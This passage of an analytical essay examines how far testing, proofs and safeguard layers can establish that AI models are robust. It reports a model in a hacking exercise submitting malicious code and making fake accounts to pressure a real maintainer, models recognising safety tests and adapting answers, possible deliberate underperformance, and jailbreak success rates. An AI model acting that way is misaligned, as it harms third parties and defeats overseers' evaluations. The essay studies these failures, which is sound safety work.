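They acknowledge another view, that the older problems were artificial and the new ones are harder because they are real. Both views can be true. Showing that someone can misuse a product is valuable even without an exact definition of harm, but an exact definition makes it much easier to tell whether this year's defence is better than last year's.

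### Models that recognise tests

Good test results may not show how a neural network will behave in ordinary use if it can recognise when it is being tested. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Suppose a model recognises 9,000 of 10,000 tests as tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it would behave in real use. Only the other 1,000 tests are informative, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, a perfect score shows that it can behave well, but not that it will do so in real use.

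Models can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

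Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the episode in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It is therefore doubtful that the model behaved this way because it honestly mistook its situation for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

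Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often wrote that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or better recognition of tests explains the improvement. Models would behave well in tests under either explanation, so more tests of the same kind won't show which is right. Evaluators could compare only the runs in which a model gives no sign of recognising a test, but a model may recognise a test without giving any sign.

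Anthropic's August 2026 report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, but listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

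The argument that a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage weakens as models become more capable. It also depends on tests that measure the model's full abilities, and a model that recognised such a test could deliberately underperform. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions.

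One remedy is to watch models in real use. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and also has AI agents look for misbehaviour. Monitoring avoids the problem that models may behave differently in tests than in use, but it detects a failure only after it has begun. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

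### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A count of failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing in other cases. A model's answers are partly random, so a request that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues measured the chance of a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability, for each request in a test set. They then used the highest probabilities in that set to forecast the highest ones in a much larger set.

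Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Under a standard assumption about extreme values, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C / n^k

where C and k are constants that Jones and colleagues fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 100 million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in a million. On a base-10 scale, −log Q has fallen from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter again with each tenfold increase, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 requests and about 3.4 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about once in 2,400 tries, although a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have shown no harmful answers at all.

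Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried for this task, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they tended to overestimate the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the whole sample instead of its extremes, was too low 72% of the time.

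Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate quickly. Real harmful answers can take many forms. A smaller experiment with freely written answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts, but it required sampling at least 100 answers to each request.

Rare failures also become likely over many requests. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

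The forecasts improve on counting failures, but they have limits. Jones and colleagues tested them on sets up to a thousand times larger than the sample, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to extend that far, but checking this would take millions to billions of requests. They also assumed that the test requests and real ones come from the same source, and note that attackers may adapt to the model. The method therefore helps with rare failures, but not with kinds of input that the tests leave out.

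### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for failures. One such search found a strategy that beat KataGo nearly every time, though a sample of ordinary games would have made it look almost unbeatable. A single failure refutes the claim that a model never fails.

But a search doesn't give a failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. If it finds nothing, the model may be robust or the search may not have been good enough. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so a developer who used only that one could have missed more than half of them.

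Sampling and searching therefore suit different risks. A developer needs a sample of ordinary questions to estimate how often a medical chatbot will mislead ordinary patients. Finding out whether someone could make it reveal patients' records requires people who will try hard to do so. If they fail, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried.

### Pilots and doctors

The main objection to this argument is that we already trust opaque systems after testing them. Nobody can read the brain of a pilot or a surgeon, and both get their licences by passing exams. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 300 questions would show only, with 95% confidence, that a surgeon gets fewer than 1 in 100 such questions wrong. If we accept that evidence for a person, it seems unfair to ask for more from a model.

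The same examination score shows less about a model than about a person, because we know much more about how people fail. An examiner who watches a pilot land in a crosswind at one airport can reasonably expect the pilot to manage it at another, because that has been true of other pilots. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, the examiner starts with strong, well-founded beliefs, so a short test adds enough evidence. A model's correct answer to one question is weaker evidence about the next, because models sometimes miss easy variants of questions they answer correctly.

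This reply is good for now, though people also make mistakes that surprise their examiners. Years of experience with models could weaken it by teaching us where they tend to fail, but that knowledge will be less useful if each new model fails in new ways.

A second reply is that every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose a thousand doctors and a thousand copies of a model each get 1% of cases wrong. The total number of errors is the same, but if the model misses a certain rare disease, it does so in every hospital at once. A second opinion from another copy also helps less. If two doctors err independently, both will be wrong in 1 case in 10,000, but two copies that always agree will both be wrong in 1 case in 100.

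Doctors don't err independently, though, because some cases are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Strigini described this effect in software, where programs written by separate teams fail together more often than they would by chance. Suppose a tenth of all cases are hard, and each doctor gets 10% of those wrong and none of the others. The average error is still 1%, but two doctors will both be wrong in 1 case in 1,000. That is ten times the rate for independent errors and a tenth of the rate for two copies of the model. Using models from two companies should likewise help, but less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

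Copying also has advantages. A hospital can test a model on a million cases, more than any doctor could work through, and the results apply to every copy of that version. When developers manage to correct a flaw, they can correct it in every copy, whereas each doctor has to learn from the mistake separately.

The objection is strongest for tasks that people do badly. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. If surgeons make a serious error in 1% of some kind of operation, about 300 representative operations without one would give 95% confidence that the robot does no worse, and 3,000 would give the same confidence that it is ten times better. A hospital could run such a trial. A similar trial would be much weaker evidence about a model that accepts any text from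 the public, because some users will look for cases the trial left out.

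## Proofs of robustness and safeguards around the model

If tests can cover only a sample of inputs, developers could instead try to prove that a model is robust. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Where a proof exists, trust no longer rests on testing alone, so premise 3 fails. Another reply to the argument is that people use models inside products. A product can include filters, monitors and staff to catch the model's mistakes, so it may be robust even if the model isn't.

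### Certificates from noisy copies

Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters a model's output on a given input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified a classifier for full-size photographs. Randomized smoothing works like this:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to each. The noise has a typical size of σ per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
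2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network.
3. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.
4. Estimate pA, the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and pB, the probability that it gets the runner-up. To be safe, use a low estimate of pA and a high estimate of pB.
5. Calculate the radius within which the answer cannot change:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.33, and R is about 1.16. A change of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 steps between black and white each.

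The formula works because changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would lose the most votes from such a shift. In the example, a change of length 1 could at worst reduce the winner's share from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. A change of length 1.16 could reduce it to 50%.

This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so the method applies to an opaque network of any size. Nobody can calculate pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. The rule of three uses the same kind of statistics, but here the sampling is guaranteed to be random because the tester makes the noise. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while an answer without a certificate, based on 100 copies, took 0.15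 seconds.

| Certified radius | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Right answer, with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise. Even a radius of 3 is small compared with some attacks that people can barely see. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph by 8 steps produces a change of length 12. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a misread scan can also be certified. It also gives little protection against distribution shift, because a new scanner may change an image by much more than R.

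### Following a set of inputs through a network

Bound propagation calculates limits on each neuron's value instead of sampling inputs. Suppose two pixels can each lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron computes twice the first minus the second. Its value must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The verifier uses these limits to calculate limits for the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the output. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer.

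The limits can become too wide to be useful. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but treating their ranges separately allows any difference from −2 to 2. Better methods keep track of how the neurons' values are related. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a method that represents a set of points by a centre and several directions, with a limit on how far points can move along each direction. The values of neurons that depend on the same input then change together.

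Many networks contain neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. When the limits on a neuron's input don't determine its sign, the verifier can split the problem into two cases. Fifty such neurons could require 2^50 cases, about a million billion, so good tools split only where it helps most.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning verification tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the required property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

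The largest network entered had 138 million parameters. The largest Llama 3.1 language model has 405 billion, about 2,900 times as many. Even this comparison overstates what the verifiers can handle, since some of the problems for the largest network allowed changes to only a single pixel. Language models are transformers, and the two networks in the vision transformer benchmark had fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

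Proofs also require a large loss of accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to be easy to certify. One of them classified 57% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% would stay correct under any change of up to 8 steps per pixel. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues got 94% right without an attack and 74% under attack, but there is no proof that a better attack wouldn't lower the 74%.

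Two of the other networks show how a larger network can be more robust but harder to verify. Widening a network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered its certified accuracy against changes of up to 2 steps from 66.0% to 60.3%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wide network and 6.6% for the narrow one. The wide network may still be the more robust of the two, though nobody has been able to prove it. It would lead by 74.6% to 72.6% if every unfinished case turned out to be robust.

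### Stating a property of text

Faster verifiers won't solve the problem of defining which texts count as equivalent. An image verifier can treat every picture within a certain distance of the original as equivalent, but a small change to a sentence may reverse its meaning, and a complete rewording may preserve it. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run a model may have to try every text in the set being checked. It can avoid this only if the set has a structure, such as a formal grammar, that lets it handle many texts at once.

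One of the competition's benchmarks avoids the problem by using numbers instead of words. Its designers generated misspellings and paraphrases of sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the same answer at every point in the smallest box containing all versions of a sentence.

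Such a proof is valid for the whole box, but a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. The designers sensibly suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems, but somebody still has to judge whether the boxes contain the sentences that matter.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

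Understanding how a network works can make proofs about it much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. The researchers examined the parameters and found that each model pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number it attends to most. They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy with less computation than trying every input.

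| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the division of the model into parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models were equally accurate in all three rows. The guaranteed accuracy falls because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the parameters, and a proof has to allow for the most harmful way these could combine. In one of the proofs that needed less computation, a crude treatment of the irregularities reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained errors as a main obstacle, and the errors can build up far more in a model with dozens of layers.

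*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to use the method to judge explanations of a model as well. An accurate explanation leads to a tight guarantee and a simple one to a short proof, so an explanation that merely sounds right would do badly. This is a useful check, but current explanations of language models leave out most of the mechanism, and a proof would have to assume the worst case for everything left out.

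### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes guarantees about what an AI system does in the world as well as about its outputs. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier could produce a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model only needs to cover the effects relevant to the specification, but it should cover all of them and, where possible, err on the side of caution.

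Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and he doubts that it will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

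A benchmark in the verification competition illustrates Hatfield-Dodds's point. It uses a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can write down the set of all possible views of a taxiway, so the designers used a second network to generate images from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce. Trust again depends partly on testing whether real images taken in rain or low sun resemble the generated ones.

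The proof is still useful because it eliminates one source of error and shows engineers which assumptions to test. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provably safe systems replied that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify whatever they have built. This is a good answer for new, narrowly defined systems, but it helps little with language models already in use.

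### What AI-written proofs change

AI has made proofs and the tools for finding them much easier to write. A human team working on one theorem could not have written the 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis. AI has also improved verification. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built with Claude Code in two months, came second in the 2026 competition with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it.

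But a better prover can't prove that a network is robust if it isn't. For many ordinary networks the correct result is a counterexample, which at least shows developers what to fix. Some true statements about a network may also have no short proof. One competition benchmark translates logic puzzles into small networks so that verifying the network solves the puzzle. No known method solves all puzzles of that kind quickly, so verification can be very hard even when the network is small and all its parameters are known.

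The harder part for language models is deciding what to prove. Mathematicians agreed long ago on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. For a collision-avoidance network in the competition, engineers have written ten requirements in terms of five numbers describing the aircraft. No comparable definition exists for a harmful answer or a misleading diagnosis. AI could help draft one, but people would still have to decide whether it captures what they care about, and a flawless proof of the wrong requirement could create false confidence.

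In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposes having a powerful neural network write an ordinary program and a proof that the program is correct, then using the program instead of the network. He reports that AI managed this for 27% of tasks in the programming language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and he expects rapid improvement. The program would still need a precise specification, which is realistic for encrypting messages but not yet for recognising a tumour.

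### Safeguards around a model

Where no proof is available, a developer can try to catch failures before they do harm. An input filter examines a request before the model answers, and an output filter examines the answer before the user sees it. A monitor may read the model's reasoning or look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, so the company can close an account. The product can also decline to answer when the model's confidence is low and pass the case to a person.

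Safeguards around a model work best when a failure is easier to recognise than to avoid. An output filter can detect instructions for making a weapon however the user obtained them. But it can't detect a wrong cancer diagnosis unless it can interpret the scan, perhaps better than the model did.

Abstention helps if the model tends to be unsure about the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a model misreads 4% of scans and passes the least certain 10% to a doctor. If those include three quarters of its errors and the doctor reads every one correctly, only 1% of patients receive a wrong result. The benefit is much smaller if the model is confident about unfamiliar inputs, and the models that Kelly and colleagues tested often showed no uncertainty on questions they got wrong.

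Randomized smoothing abstains when the vote among noisy copies of an input is too close. On ImageNet, one such classifier abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 noisy copies but only 1% with 10,000. A close vote doesn't necessarily mean the input is unfamiliar, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can force the classifier to abstain often.

The people who review uncertain cases also have limited time. If a new scanner raised the share of scans the model is uncertain about from 10% to 30%, the doctor would have three times as many to read. Waymo's remote staff faced this kind of overload during the San Francisco power cut.

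### When every layer fails at once

Suppose a product has three layers, each of which misses 5% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. If all three miss the same requests, it is 5%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Even a small weakness shared by every layer can let through more requests than all the independent weaknesses combined. If 1% of requests get past every layer for the same reason, and the layers otherwise fail independently, slightly more than 1% get through, about 80 times the rate calculated by assuming full independence. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

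Safeguard layers are likely to share weaknesses when they are themselves language models trained on similar text. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks on AI agents from one public contest also worked on other models. An attacker can also look for requests that fool every layer, so failure rates measured on ordinary harmful requests may be too low.

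Repeated attempts weaken the protection too. If each attempt has a 1 in 8,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can reduce this risk by watching for failed attempts and closing the accounts behind them, which a model cannot do on its own.

Adding layers also blocks more harmless requests. If each of three layers independently blocks 1% of them, the product blocks nearly 3%, or almost 30 million a day for a product that receives a billion harmless requests daily.

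### What filters can achieve

Anthropic's classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, are a useful test of the second reply because the company compared the same model with and without them. In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that adding the classifiers to a Claude model cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by about 24%.

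The model had the same parameters in both conditions, so the improvement came entirely from the layers around it. In a public challenge that February, however, four people got past all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most harmful requests.

Because harmful requests are rare, even an increase of 0.38 percentage points can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 100 in every million requests are harmful and the filters catch 95 of them. The filters would also block about 3,800 harmless requests, so only 1 in 41 blocked requests would be harmful. People who review the blocked requests would spend most of their time on ordinary users.

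Stricter safeguards don't always mean more wrong refusals, however. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared how models handle biology questions and found that refusing harmless questions and answering dangerous ones don't trade off one for one. A developer can reduce both errors by distinguishing the two kinds of question more accurately.

### Comparing products in 2026

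In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading products. For this purpose, a jailbreak had to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the results were:

| Product | Universal jailbreak found? | Estimated cost |
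|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | Yes | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyber attacks alone |

The costs assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. Against some products, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, and FAR.AI held back some attacks. The results therefore show only that the first two products withstood a particular set of attacks.

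Later figures show the same unevenness. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

Gray Swan ran a public contest from November 16 to 27 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

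Rankings also depend on how long an attacker can keep talking to the model. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco. Attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with a single request, depending on the model, and 8% to 88% of the time in longer conversations. The two tests ranked the models differently. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the difference is consistent with what Jain and colleagues found when attackers could try repeatedly.

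### Scale or deliberate defence

FAR.AI attributes the difference between the four products to effort. The best safeguards came from more than a year of work on layered defences, and every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known type for which defences already existed. Effort is a better explanation than scale, since all four products were built on frontier models. But the companies don't publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference size might explain.

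Anthropic's more capable models also showed no sign of being safer than its lightweight one. On F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which test models against common attacks, the lightweight Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 94.6 for security, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 92.3. The differences are small, and F5 also sells security products. In Gray Swan's tests, the two OpenAI models' results were closer to each other than either was to Google's.

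Scale may still help indirectly. Conley and Chang cite analyses that link better scores on single-request tests to growing capability. A more capable model should also make a better filter, because it can recognise a harmful request in an unusual form. But a developer must decide to build the filter to get that benefit, and the 2026 comparisons suggest that such decisions can matter more than the size of the underlying model.

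### Models without outer layers

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters or account monitoring. The only remaining safeguards are those that training put into the parameters, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and users can weaken these with further training. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. This is probably safer than trying to delete the knowledge afterwards, since Shone and Dunlap found that most "unlearning" methods seemed only to hide it.

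A fair safety test has to reflect the difference between closed models, which companies can surround with filters, and open-weight models, which users can run without them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests closed models through their companies' own services and open-weight models without outer filters. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests.

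*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that open-weight models, as released, are generally about as safe as closed models, except on biological risks, where they score notably lower. SecureBio found the strongest safeguards in a handful of closed models. These findings are compatible, because the average closed model may be no safer than the average open one even if the safest models are all closed.

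A company can also fix a hosted product after release. SecureBio saw some models' scores change from one day to the next and took this as evidence that companies were adjusting the safeguards. But people can keep using the old version of an open-weight model after its developer publishes a safer one, so a jailbreak that works on release day will still work on that version.

If one product refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another. SecureBio therefore argues that the best safeguards offer little practical security if a capable, permissive model is free to download. This is true only for harms the free model is capable enough to assist with. For other harms, safeguards on the leading products still prevent or delay misuse.

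*Guardrails Under Test*, an analysis of terrorist misuse of AI from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, questions whether developers should release a model at all if it has dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Companies that host an open-weight model can restore filters and monitoring for their own customers, but not for someone who runs it on a private computer.
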